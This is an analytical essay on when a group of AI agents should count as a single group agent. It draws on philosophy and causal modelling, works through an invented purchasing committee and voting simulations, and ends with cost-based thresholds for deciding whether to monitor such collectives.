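# The costs of seeing too much or too little agency in AI collectives

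## AI collectives and the two ways of misclassifying them

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task through a series of actions such as searching, writing code, sending messages or placing orders. An AI collective is a group of AI agents, called its members, whose actions affect one another.

People routinely speak of human groups as single agents, saying that a country wants a piece of land or that a company has a new strategy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) observes that such statements are usually approximations but still help people predict what will happen. It is easy to speak of AI collectives in the same way, but whether a particular collective is an agent is a question of fact. Some may be group agents, meaning that the collective itself represents its surroundings, has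 goals and acts on those goals. Any other collective is an aggregate, even if its joint behaviour is complex.

An observer can see too little agency in an AI collective or too much. Jørgensen and colleagues worry about seeing too little, because several simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals distinct from those of any member, and nobody would be looking for it. An observer who sees too much may trust or blame an agent that does not exist.

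### Three kinds of collective

The easiest kind of AI collective to picture is a team under a coordinator. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026), a survey of software designs for AI agents, describes a central agent, the orchestrator, that interprets the task, makes a plan, splits the work among specialised agents and combines their results. For large projects, developers add layers of management between the orchestrator and the specialised agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) lists the choices a designer makes in such a system: how to combine the members' outputs (by majority vote, for example), whether the orchestrator can overrule a member, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when to stop. The choice about memory matters here because a collective that keeps nothing between rounds has little in which to hold a lasting belief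 or goal of its own.

A collective can also consist of many copies of one model. One common design listed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) is the "parallel swarm", in which many nearly identical agents run at once and then pool their results. The experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) used teams whose members all ran on the same Anthropic model and worked towards a shared goal, though each member could have its own role, tools and starting task. Two copies that have received different instructions and messages can reach opposite conclusions, so sharing a model does not make them one agent.

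Another type of collective is the open population, in which agents with different owners meet on the internet or in a market. *Governance by Design* (2026) contrasts open populations with the systems that dominated until 2025, in which developers fixed every role and workflow inside one organisation and somebody was in charge of the whole. An open population isn't confined to one organisation, and nobody is in charge of it. Each agent responds to its own incentives, and the overall pattern results from those separate responses.

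These kinds overlap in practice, and a collective's kind doesn't determine whether it is a group agent. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), group agents such as fully automated corporations could be designed deliberately or emerge from markets in AI services. Conversely, a tightly run team may contain only one agent of interest. If the orchestrator does all the planning and uses the other members as tools, its beliefs and goals explain the team's behaviour, and the team as a whole has none of its own.

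### The conditions for agency

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), gave the account of group agents on which much of the later debate draws. It starts from a general definition of an agent, which List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, states as three conditions:

- The entity has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
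- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
- It can act on its environment on the basis of these states, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

List illustrates agency with a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. Many animals and some robots meet this fairly low standard.

A crowd of pedestrians on a busy street is an aggregate. Each pedestrian has beliefs and goals, but the crowd has no belief about where it is and no destination. If the crowd blocks the road, that is the joint effect of many people walking separately, and supposing that the crowd wanted to block the road does not explain the blockage any better.

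A firm looks different on all three counts. Its accounts, forecasts and reports represent its situation, and its staff rely on them even if no one person has read them all. Its board adopts targets that stay in force when board members leave. Its managers use the reports when they sign contracts and move money in pursuit of those targets. Economists accordingly model firms as rational actors, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human does. Disagreement inside the firm does not rule out treating it as an agent, as long as explaining its overall behaviour still requires referring to the firm's own goals.

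Cooperation alone does not make a collective an agent. Striking workers coordinate and may share an intention, but List attributes the agency to the individual strikers. This restriction is important for AI collectives because developers commonly give every member the same goal and plenty of ways to communicate. Such a team may cooperate very well and still be an aggregate.

### A purchasing committee of three agents

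Harder cases lie between the crowd and the firm, and the calculations later on use an invented one. A manufacturer hands its purchasing to three AI agents, A, B and C. For each proposed order, they consider whether the supplier is reliable and whether the manufacturer needs the goods. The manufacturer's policy is to buy if both answers are yes and otherwise not. The agents decide any question by majority vote. A human purchasing manager oversees the arrangement and has to decide how to regard it.

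Suppose first that the software only counts the votes on each order and then discards everything. This tallying committee is an aggregate, because its three members have views but the committee has nowhere to hold a view of its own.

Suppose instead that the software writes each majority finding into a shared file, that earlier findings bind later decisions, and that the committee works to a standing target, such as eight weeks of stock at the lowest cost. This record-keeping committee has something that functions as beliefs and something that functions as a goal, and it places orders based on both. It is a much better candidate for a group agent, although the members, the model they run on and the voting rule may all be the same as before. A manager who sees only the orders could easily miss the difference.

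### The intentional stance and the sceptics

One well-known approach to such cases is to ask what helps with prediction. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three strategies. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. This can look too permissive, since one could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by treating it as an agent that wants to stay there. Dennett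 replies that treating the lectern this way yields no prediction that one did not already have.

Dennett holds that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a large amount of a system's behaviour, the system really is a believer, and there is no further fact to find. List treats such predictive success only as evidence that the three conditions hold. The two could therefore disagree about the tallying committee. If the manager found that treating it as "one cautious buyer" predicted its orders extremely well, Dennett would have reason to call it an agent. List could look inside the committee, find neither a file nor a target, and decline to call it one.

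List argues that we have provisional grounds for thinking some groups literally meet the conditions for agency. On this argument, social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of firms and states without ascribing agency to them, and when an explanation requires a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. Sceptics reply that such ascriptions are only a manner of speaking. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, holds that groups are individuals who have synchronised their behaviour, and that talk of group agents is a convenient abbreviation. Spiegel compares such talk to the gas laws, which are simpler than a description of every particle but still reduce to the statistics of particles.

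Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, attacks the realist case at a more specific point. List and Pettit lean on the fact that majority voting can produce contradictions even when every voter is consistent. The purchasing committee can run into this problem:

| | Is the supplier reliable? | Does the firm need the goods? | Should the firm buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
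| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row contradicts the firm's own policy. To act coherently, the committee needs some rule for setting aside a majority view. It could vote only on the first two questions and let the answers determine the purchase. The firm would then buy even though two of the three members oppose it. List and Pettit conclude that a group which corrects itself in this way forms attitudes that cannot simply be read off from its members' attitudes on each question, and that we must therefore treat the group as an agent.

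Moen objects that B can foresee this. B does not want the purchase, so B votes that the supplier is unreliable, which flips the majority on that question and defeats the order. B's preference has then decided the matter, and the committee has officially found the supplier unreliable even though A and B both disagree. An observer can make sense of this finding by looking at B's motives, but not by treating it as the committee's sincere belief.

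This is a good objection to realism about many human committees. How far it applies to AI collectives depends on whether the members care about the result and anticipate one another's votes. Training and instructions may encourage or discourage this, so it is worth testing for in each collective. The more general scepticism does not remove the practical problem. If no group is literally an agent, every literal attribution of agency to a group is a mistake, and nobody can overlook a group agent. But Spiegel accepts that the abbreviation is useful, and it is plainly more useful for the record-keeping committee than for the pedestrians. A sceptic can read "group agent" as short for a collective that we understand better as one agent than as many, and can still ask what harm comes from getting that wrong.

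### What agency does not settle

Calling a collective an agent is a limited claim, but observers tend to read more into it. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), an essay on AI agents that came to follow conventions of their own, notes that when a system acts without human intervention, it is tempting to ask whether the system should bear the responsibility. On List's account, responsibility requires considerably more than agency. The entity must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to that judgement, have access to the information the judgement requires, and have control over its choice. Animals can be agents without meeting the first requirement. So can the record-keeping committee, which might pursue cheap stock competently without being able to consider whether a supplier's labour practices make a purchase wrong. If people hold it responsible anyway, they may leave a responsibility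 gap, which is a harm that someone should answer for but for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility.

Legal personhood is a separate matter. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes it as a status conferred by law that makes its holder capable of bearing rights and duties. A newborn child has that status but can do almost nothing with it. The manufacturer in the example also has it, so the contracts with suppliers are the manufacturer's. The committee could meet all of List's requirements for group agency and still have no standing in court.

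Consciousness is the most contentious of these properties. List argues that agency is a matter of how a system functions, which outsiders can study, whereas consciousness is a matter of having experiences, and that a firm can have agency without having experiences. Fourie reports that the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, by contrast, thinks only a conscious mind has real intentions and a corporation has only "as if" intentions. On his view, a group must be conscious to be an agent in the full sense. This report uses List's definition, under which evidence that a collective has goals is not evidence that it feels anything.

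### The two errors

Over-attribution is treating an aggregate as a group agent, or crediting a group agent with more than it has. Under-attribution is treating a group agent as an aggregate, or crediting it with less than it has. For the basic verdict there are four possibilities:

| Observer's verdict | In fact a group agent | In fact an aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| "It is a group agent" | Correct: the manager examines the record-keeping committee's own file and target | Over-attribution: the manager relies on a purchasing strategy that the tallying committee does not have |
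| "It is an aggregate" | Under-attribution: the manager checks A, B and C and never looks at the file or the target | Correct: the manager looks to the three members and the voting rule to explain the tallying committee's orders |

The table leaves out errors of degree. A manager can correctly see the record-keeping committee as an agent but still attribute too much agency to it by expecting it to feel bound by a promise to a supplier. Another manager might attribute too little, recognizing that the committee aims at low cost but missing that the contents of its file have biased it against an entire region's suppliers.

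Observers can also attribute agency to the wrong agent. According to *The Hermon Moment*, after a complex collective has done something, human observers look for a leader to blame, and they may blame a visible coordinator that was not the main source of what happened. If the collective was a group agent, this is under-attribution, even though the observer readily attributes agency, because the observer has assigned the group's goal to one of its members.

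A collective can be harmful even when it is correctly classified as an aggregate. Jørgensen and colleagues mention AI agents that each act rationally under competitive pressure and together quickly use up a resource they all depend on. This can happen without any shared goal, and an observer who looked for a group agent behind it would be looking for the wrong cause.

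## What makes an attribution of group agency mistaken

An attribution of group agency can be mistaken only if there is a fact about whether the group is an agent, and it isn't obvious that there is one. Agency seems to come in degrees, with no sharp line between a thermostat and a firm. Two careful observers can also disagree about whether a system is an agent because they describe it differently.

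### Agency and the observer's frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

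The boundary is the easiest case. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Adaptation similarly depends on which changes count. A program that follows one fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

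Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables an observer puts into the causal model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes an awkward case for an algorithm from *Discovering Agents* (2022) that searches causal models for agents. Given two models of a mouse looking for cheese that describe essentially the same causal structure, the algorithm finds an agent only in the one where the modeller has labelled certain variables as "mechanisms".

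Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw a similar conclusion about goals in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They hold that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that researchers instead measure how well a formal model fits a system.

An attribution of group agency can still be mistaken even though it depends on a frame. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the track, but someone who states the passenger's speed relative to the track can still get it wrong. Likewise, once the purchasing manager has said what counts as the committee and what goal it is supposed to have, the attribution is mistaken if the committee doesn't behave as if it had that goal.

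Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong for an observer with a practical question. If the manager wants to know what the committee will order when a supplier raises its prices, only some ways of drawing the boundary and naming the goal will predict this. Abel and colleagues mention such usefulness, which they trace to Dennett, as one possible principle for choosing a frame. On that principle, an attribution is mistaken when it leads the observer to expect the wrong behaviour. A claim of degree, such as "the committee mostly acts as one buyer", can be mistaken in the same way.

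### Treating a group as one agent in a model

Jørgensen and colleagues make this idea precise by treating a group as an agent to the extent that a model of it as one rational agent predicts how it responds to interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the members or their circumstances. Interventions matter because ordinary observation may not reveal how two groups differ. The tallying committee and the record-keeping committee could place identical orders for months and start to differ only when somebody changes a price or replaces a member.

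The method uses two causal models. The detailed one contains every member, and the simple one contains a single decision-maker in place of the group. A translation turns each change in the detailed model into a change in the simple one. The simple model is valid if it makes no difference whether one works out the consequences first and then translates, or translates first and then works out the consequences:

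P[τ(V) after y] = P*[V* after ω(y)]

Here y is a change to the detailed model, V is what happens in that model, τ translates the outcome, and ω translates the change. The starred symbols belong to the simple model. The group counts as an agent if the single decision-maker chooses what is best for some stated goal in every circumstance. When the two sides match only roughly, group agency is a matter of degree, measured by the size of the mismatch.

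Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the actor-critic design, a standard way of building programs that learn from reward. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's only objective is accuracy, so correctly predicting a low reward is as good as correctly predicting a high one. The actor's only objective is to choose actions that the critic rates highly, which means that neither part is maximising the actual reward.

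Suppose action 1 leads to state X 60% of the time and action 0 leads there 30% of the time. State X brings a reward with probability 0.9, and the alternative state does so with probability 0.2. An accurate critic rates action 1 at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 and action 0 at 0.41, so the actor picks action 1. If somebody then changes the environment so that state X brings a reward with probability only 0.1, the ratings become 0.14 and 0.17, and the actor switches to action 0. Together, the actor and critic adapt to the change in reward exactly as a single reward-maximiser would.

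A standard method for reading incentives off a single-agent diagram implies that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, even though the system plainly steers it. *Discovering Agents* had already considered redrawing the pair as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues resolve the puzzle by proving that the redrawn model is valid, because the single-agent and two-agent models select the same action under every change to how actions lead to states or how states lead to rewards. An observer who examined only the parts would miss the goal that best explains what the system does.

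However, the proof covers only some interventions. It assumes that the critic predicts perfectly, and it includes no translation for tampering with the critic. If an attacker made the critic overrate action 0, the actor would choose action 0 and lose reward, but someone who treated the pair as one reward-maximiser would expect action 1. For that intervention, it is better to treat the actor and critic as two separate parts.

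Sharing a goal does not make two members one agent on this test. For example, two AI agents might each have to choose between an old and a new file format. Each receives 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and 0 if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the new format, but two separate agents can get stuck with the old one because neither gains by switching alone. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that whether a group is an agent can depend on how its members reason. If each member assumes the other will adapt to its choice, both choose the new format and the one-agent model becomes valid.

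### Countries as voters and as agents

Exact matches will be rare outside small examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation that allowed partial matches, with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighed a private benefit from their own country's pollution against harm from the world total. The researchers then lowered the benefit for particular citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium, in which no citizen could do better by voting differently.

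The simple model replaced each country's citizens with one agent whose preferences had the same mathematical form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of interventions how to translate changes to citizens into changes to these national preferences. The experimenters tested the result on 500 new sets and compared it with a baseline that always predicted pollution would stay at its pre-intervention levels.

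| Voting rule | Average error, baseline | Average error, countries as agents | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, and the country adopts the level with the highest total benefit. Payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy, which removes the motive for the insincere voting that Moen describes. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under random dictator, it picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

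The percentages do not measure agency. Under VCG, the sum of the citizens' preferences has the same form as one citizen's, so the one-agent model is exactly right and the remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect learning. Under random dictator, much of the error comes from the lottery, which no model could predict from the interventions alone. Even the baseline's error is almost four times as large under this rule as under the others.

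A more serious limitation is the choice of baseline, which predicts that nothing will change. That is easy to beat, and a neural network trained to predict pollution directly, with no mention of national goals, might have beaten it just as easily. The simulation therefore shows that treating some countries as agents predicts well, but not that it predicts better than the best alternative, which is what a sceptic like Spiegel would want to know.

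The VCG result also gives a case where a behavioural test could flag an aggregate as a group agent. A VCG country is a perfect agent on this test, but inside it somebody only collects reports and adds them up, much as in the tallying committee. It may still be an aggregate on List's three conditions.

The test could also miss group agents. A group may have a goal that the modeller's chosen formula cannot express, or its members may still be learning and cycling through strategies, which a model built on equilibria does not capture. Larger groups are also hard to model. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that watch each other while looking for cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed to find the solution grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest testing groups of language-model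 agents in this way, for example to see if two AI debaters meant to oppose each other have started to act as one, but they have not run such a test.

### Trivial agency

Some goal fits any behaviour, which is a problem for any test of agency that looks for a fitting goal. If we assume a rock values every outcome equally, for example, then whatever it does is optimal, because nothing else would have been better. Abel and colleagues point out that the same argument works for every system with outputs. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that everything is an agent relative to such a constant utility, but observe that the description makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantive ones.

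They exclude these cases by reserving the term "non-trivial agent" for something that changes how it responds to its inputs in at least some circumstances. Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that switching it on cools the room. An ordinary thermostat fails the condition because it will still switch the heater on when the room is cold. A system that detected the change and reversed its rule would pass.

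From this they conclude that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member keeps the same rule however everything else changes. This holds provided that the simple model covers all the relevant changes and distinguishes between different inputs to the members. The result could help rule out group agency by design. If A, B and C each followed a fixed checklist, the manager would have good grounds for calling the tallying committee an aggregate.

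It is less clear what counts as a fixed rule for a language model. A model whose weights no longer change always maps the same text to the same output probabilities. If the rule is that whole mapping, it never changes, and no group of such models could qualify. If the rule includes the model's instructions, it changes whenever they do. The answer therefore depends on the choice of frame, which the modeller should state before drawing any conclusion.

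Excluding systems that follow a fixed rule does not rule out empty goals either. A system that changed its rule erratically would meet this condition, yet a utility function that gives every outcome the same value would still fit whatever the system did. Anyone who attributes a goal to a collective therefore also needs to say what behaviour would count against the attribution. "The committee wants to keep eight weeks of stock" easily meets this requirement, since an order for a year's stock would be evidence against it.

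### A test for synergy

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines whether a group carries information about its own future that its members do not carry separately, a property known as synergy. It does not try to identify a goal.

In the experiment, ten AI agents, all running on GPT-4.1, played a guessing game. Each picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum had to equal a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. In Riedl's example, the target is 55. If everyone guesses 5, the total is too low, but if everyone then moves to 6, it is too high. Agents who all reason alike can go back and forth forever, and the group succeeds only if some members guess differently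 from others.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The plain version explained the game. Another gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The last added a request to think about what the other agents might do. One of the measures was

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

where V is the group's error, X is one member's guess, and I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The sum runs over all the members. A positive S means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the members' separate contributions can account for. Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data, in order to see what chance and ordinary trends would produce.

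When pooled, the groups showed synergy under all three sets of instructions, including the plain one. The finding depends on pooling many groups, because only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% significance level on the measure above, which is no more than chance would produce. On a separate measure based on pairs of agents, about 32% passed, and the rate was lowest, at 18%, among the agents told to think about others.

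Those same agents' groups were the only ones in which the guesses of any three members, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error. The agents also settled into distinct and lasting roles most often. Riedl concludes that instructions can turn an aggregate into an integrated, goal-directed unit. Yet the three sets of instructions did not produce significantly different success rates. Riedl did find that groups performed better when they combined synergy with overlapping information, but neither predicted success on its own.

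The result also depended on the analysis. Riedl repeated the pairwise test with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. After a correction for trends over time, all the groups showed synergy except those told to think about others. When the comparison was with simulated agents that kept halving the range, only the groups told to think about others showed it. Riedl considers the second comparison stricter, and it is probably closer to the question, but a manager could not safely classify a single committee on evidence that reverses with the choice of analysis. Riedl also tried four other models. The three more capable ones won between 51% and 75% of their games and showed similar signs of synergy, while the smallest mostly failed at the task.

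Even a clear positive result on these measures would not establish group agency. *Greater than the parts*, a review of the mathematics behind them, reports that they also detect emergence in simulated flocks of birds and in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, though a moving pattern of cells has no goal. Riedl also warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition. In the guessing game, every member's instructions included the goal, so the results can be explained without an aim that belongs to the group alone.

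A negative score can also mislead. Suppose that the record-keeping committee's file carries one bit of information about its next decision, and that all three members have read the file. The group's state carries one bit and so does each member's, so S is 1 − 3 = −2. The score is negative because the members share their records, which is what made the committee a good candidate for agency. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* accordingly treats a positive score as sufficient for emergence but not necessary. Riedl's pairwise measure, for its part, cannot detect synergy that needs three or more members. Averages can also hide variation over time. *Flickering Emergences* (Varley, 2022) shows that a system can have an emergent property on average but lose it in particular states.

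### Systems that are multi-agent in name

Some attributions go wrong before anyone runs a test, because the vocabulary already suggests the answer. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that many language-model systems sold as "multi-agent" lack what that term has meant in computer science since the 1980s and 1990s. Their complaint has four parts:

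- Developers mostly train language models singly, to answer users. The models then cooperate because a script or an orchestrator makes them, and not because they negotiate or reason about one another's intentions.
- The environment is usually text designed around language models, where older research assumed a world that many kinds of agents could share.
- Members usually take turns or run in parallel batches, whereas independent agents act at their own times.
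- Researchers often report "emergent" behaviour without defining or measuring it.

La Malfa and colleagues support the last two points with surveys of the literature. They found 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that dealt explicitly with agents acting at their own times. For scale, they mention a public list of more than 1,400 papers on language-model agents. Of more than 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour, only a few defined a clear measure of it. The others mostly described whatever seemed most striking, as in a study of agents building a society in the game Minecraft.

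Words like "team" and "society" call for caution because some of the systems they describe are closer to an ensemble, which combines many separate answers to the same question. An observer who credits an ensemble with a strategy is over-attributing agency. La Malfa and colleagues consider the reply that biologists and economists also study flocks and markets by observation. That may justify describing a pattern without measuring it, but not inferring long-range planning from the description. The counts end in 2025, and developers have changed their designs quickly since then.

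As a test of group agency, however, this list of features would produce both false negatives and false positives. It concerns whether the members are independent agents who interact socially, but a collective can be a single agent even if they aren't. The actor and the critic never negotiate, yet together they pursue reward. A busy market could have every feature on the list and still have no goal of its own. Central scripting might even make a group agent more likely, if the script maintains shared records and a standing target.

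### The wrong boundary and the wrong goal

A manager can correctly say that there is an agent in the purchasing department and still be wrong about where it is. For example, a manager who thinks the agent consists of A, B and C might replace all three after a run of bad orders. If the bad orders continue, the beliefs and the target behind them were probably in a file the members shared. The manager could check by clearing the file and keeping the members. If the orders then change, a useful boundary around the agent has to include the file.

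An attribution can also draw the agent's boundary too widely. In the random-dictator simulation, an observer who knew which citizen each country had drawn as dictator could predict pollution from those citizens' preferences. Treating the whole country as the agent would hide the person whose goals explain the result. An observer could make the same mistake with an AI team whose orchestrator makes all the decisions.

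Goals are harder to pin down because several can fit the same record of behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard ask what a mouse wants when it runs towards cheese. It might want that piece or any piece, to eat it now or to keep it for later, or just to stop being hungry. The committee's aim of "low cost" is also ambiguous. It could mean the lowest price on the invoice or the lowest total including delivery, and if every supplier so far has charged the same for delivery, every past order fits both. The two aims will favour different orders when a supplier offers cheap goods with expensive shipping. A manager who has guessed the wrong aim will then be surprised by the committee's choice, despite being right that the committee is an agent.

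Poor performance can also mislead an observer about goals. A committee that keeps overpaying may not care about cost, or it may care and be bad at finding suppliers. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these possibilities by estimating a model's ability from subtasks, then measuring how much of that ability it uses on the full task. A manager could similarly ask the committee just to find the cheapest supplier for one item. If it succeeds at that and still overpays in its ordinary work, lack of ability is a poor explanation.

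Examining an agent's internal states can also help identify mistaken attributions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioural tests with an analysis of one agent's internal states. The analysis recovered the agent's estimate of its own position, the location of its goal, and plans several steps long. In the behavioural tests, irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected the agent's behaviour, so an observer relying on behaviour alone might have named the wrong goal.

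Some of a collective's relevant states may be in messages and shared files, which are easier to read than the inside of a neural network. But a written target does not always govern behaviour. If the manager changes the figure in the file from eight weeks of stock to four and the orders stay the same, the committee is pursuing something else.

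## How the costs of the two errors can be compared

A manager who has changed the target in the committee's file and watched the orders that followed may still be unsure whether the committee is a group agent, but the department has to keep running. How sure the manager needs to be before treating the committee as an agent depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### The attribution threshold

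Let p be the probability that a collective is a group agent, O the cost of over-attribution and U the cost of under-attribution. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Treating the collective as an agent is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)O. Treating it as an aggregate is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pU. Attribution is cheaper on average when

(1 − p)O < pU

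Adding pO to both sides gives O < p(O + U), and therefore

p > O / (O + U)

The right-hand side is the attribution threshold. If the two errors cost the same, it is 0.5, and the manager should choose the more likely verdict. The threshold falls as under-attribution costs more and rises as over-attribution costs more. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the manager can measure both in euros or both in hours.

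We can give correct verdicts a cost of zero even though recognising a group agent can bring real benefits. Haselton and Nettle (2006) point out in *The Paranoid Optimist* that one can always restate a benefit as the cost of missing it. If spotting a group agent would save the firm from a run of bad orders, that saving belongs in U, the cost of missing a group agent.

Doctors use the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version, proposed by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975, in which a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected utility. That point depends on the disease and the treatment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and they have to act quickly.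 But they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

The probability p is the chance that the committee meets whatever standard of agency the manager has set. A p of 0.3 means there are three chances in ten that the committee meets that standard, not that it is three-tenths of an agent.

### Two decisions at p = 0.3

Suppose the purchasing software does keep a shared file, but the manager doesn't know whether the file governs the orders. The members might ignore it and hold a new vote each time, in which case the committee is an aggregate. The manager puts the probability of group agency at 0.3.

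One decision is whether to pay somebody to read the joint record regularly and check its findings and target. If the record turns out to have no effect on the orders, the firm has wasted some hours of work, so O = 1. If the record does govern the orders and nobody reads it, a false finding about a supplier could distort purchases for months, so U = 9.

The other decision arises when the committee drops a supplier without good reason. The supplier complains, the firm replies that "the system decided", and an outside auditor has to judge whether to accept this excuse. If the auditor accepts it and there was no group agent, nobody answers for the harm, so O = 9. If the auditor rejects it and there was a group agent, the firm's staff take somewhat more blame than they deserve, so U = 1.

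| Decision | O | U | Threshold | Expected cost of attribution | Expected cost of non-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the joint record | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 |
| Accept "the system decided" | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |

At p = 0.3, the manager should monitor the record and the auditor should reject the excuse. This leaves open whether different verdicts for different purposes are defensible.

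The costs are invented, but there is some reason to set O high for the excuse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that expressions such as "the AI decided" can obscure decisions made by people and spread responsibility thinly among developers, deployers and operators. The calculation also favors the firm by assuming that group agency alone would make the excuse a good one. On List's account, responsibility requires much more than agency, so the probability that the excuse is good must be lower than 0.3.

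A moderate difference in costs moves the threshold a long way. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, analyse a formula that reduces to 1/(1 + z) for someone who always takes the better option, where z is the ratio of the larger cost to the smaller. The threshold is 0.5 when z is 1, 0.25 when z is 3, 0.1 when z is 9 and 0.01 when z is 99. Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 therefore lowers the threshold slightly more than raising it from 3 to 99.

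### Testing before deciding

Before deciding whether to monitor, the manager could hire a specialist to test whether the file governs the orders. Without the test, the manager's best option is to monitor, at an expected cost of 0.7. If the test is never wrong, the manager can use it to monitor only when there is a group agent, and the expected cost of error drops to zero. Buying the test at a price of 0.5 therefore saves 0.2. At a price of 0.8, it is cheaper to monitor without testing, even though the work will probably be wasted.

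In general, a perfect test is worth the smaller of (1 − p)O and pU. For the monitoring decision, its value peaks at 0.9, when p equals the threshold of 0.1, and shrinks towards zero as the manager approaches certainty either way.

An imperfect test can be worth little. Suppose 30 of 100 committees like this one are group agents and the other 70 are aggregates, and a test is right 80% of the time for both kinds. It misses 6 group agents, at a cost of 54, and wrongly flags 14 aggregates, at a cost of 14. The total is 68, compared with 70 for monitoring all 100 committees without a test, so the test saves only 0.02 per committee. If it were right 90% of the time, it would save 0.36 per committee. At 75%, acting on its results would cost 85, and the manager would do better to monitor every committee.

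These figures illustrate a principle from medicine. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful only if the result is likely to change what the doctor does. Present measures of synergy are unlikely to come close to 80% accuracy at identifying group agents, since some of Riedl's results reversed depending on which analysis was used. When monitoring is cheap, the lack of a better test of agency is a poor reason to delay it.

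### Five senses of "worse"

One error can be worse than the other because it costs more each time, happens more often, has a higher expected cost, is harder to detect or reverse, or affects people who had no say. In the decision about whether to monitor the same 100 committees, which error is worse depends on which of these criteria is used. The table compares monitoring all the committees, which risks only over-attribution, with monitoring none, which risks only under-attribution.

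| Sense of "worse" | Over-attribution | Under-attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per error | 1 | 9 |
| Frequency | 70 errors | 30 errors |
| Expected cost | 70 in total | 270 in total |
| Detection and reversal | Easier: the reader may notice that orders ignore the file, and can stop reading | Harder: nobody reads the file, so little prompts a correction |
| Who pays | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and any suppliers wrongly ruled out |

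Monitoring everything leads to more than twice as many errors as monitoring nothing, but at about a quarter of the cost. McKay and Efferson give the example of a winnower, a farm machine that blows chaff out of grain. If losing wheat is worse than keeping chaff, the farmer should turn the blower down, even though this causes more errors overall.

An error that is hard to detect will also seem rarer than it is. If a firm seldom discovers the group agents it has missed, its records of past mistakes will include few of these errors, and a manager who relies on those records will set both p and U too low.

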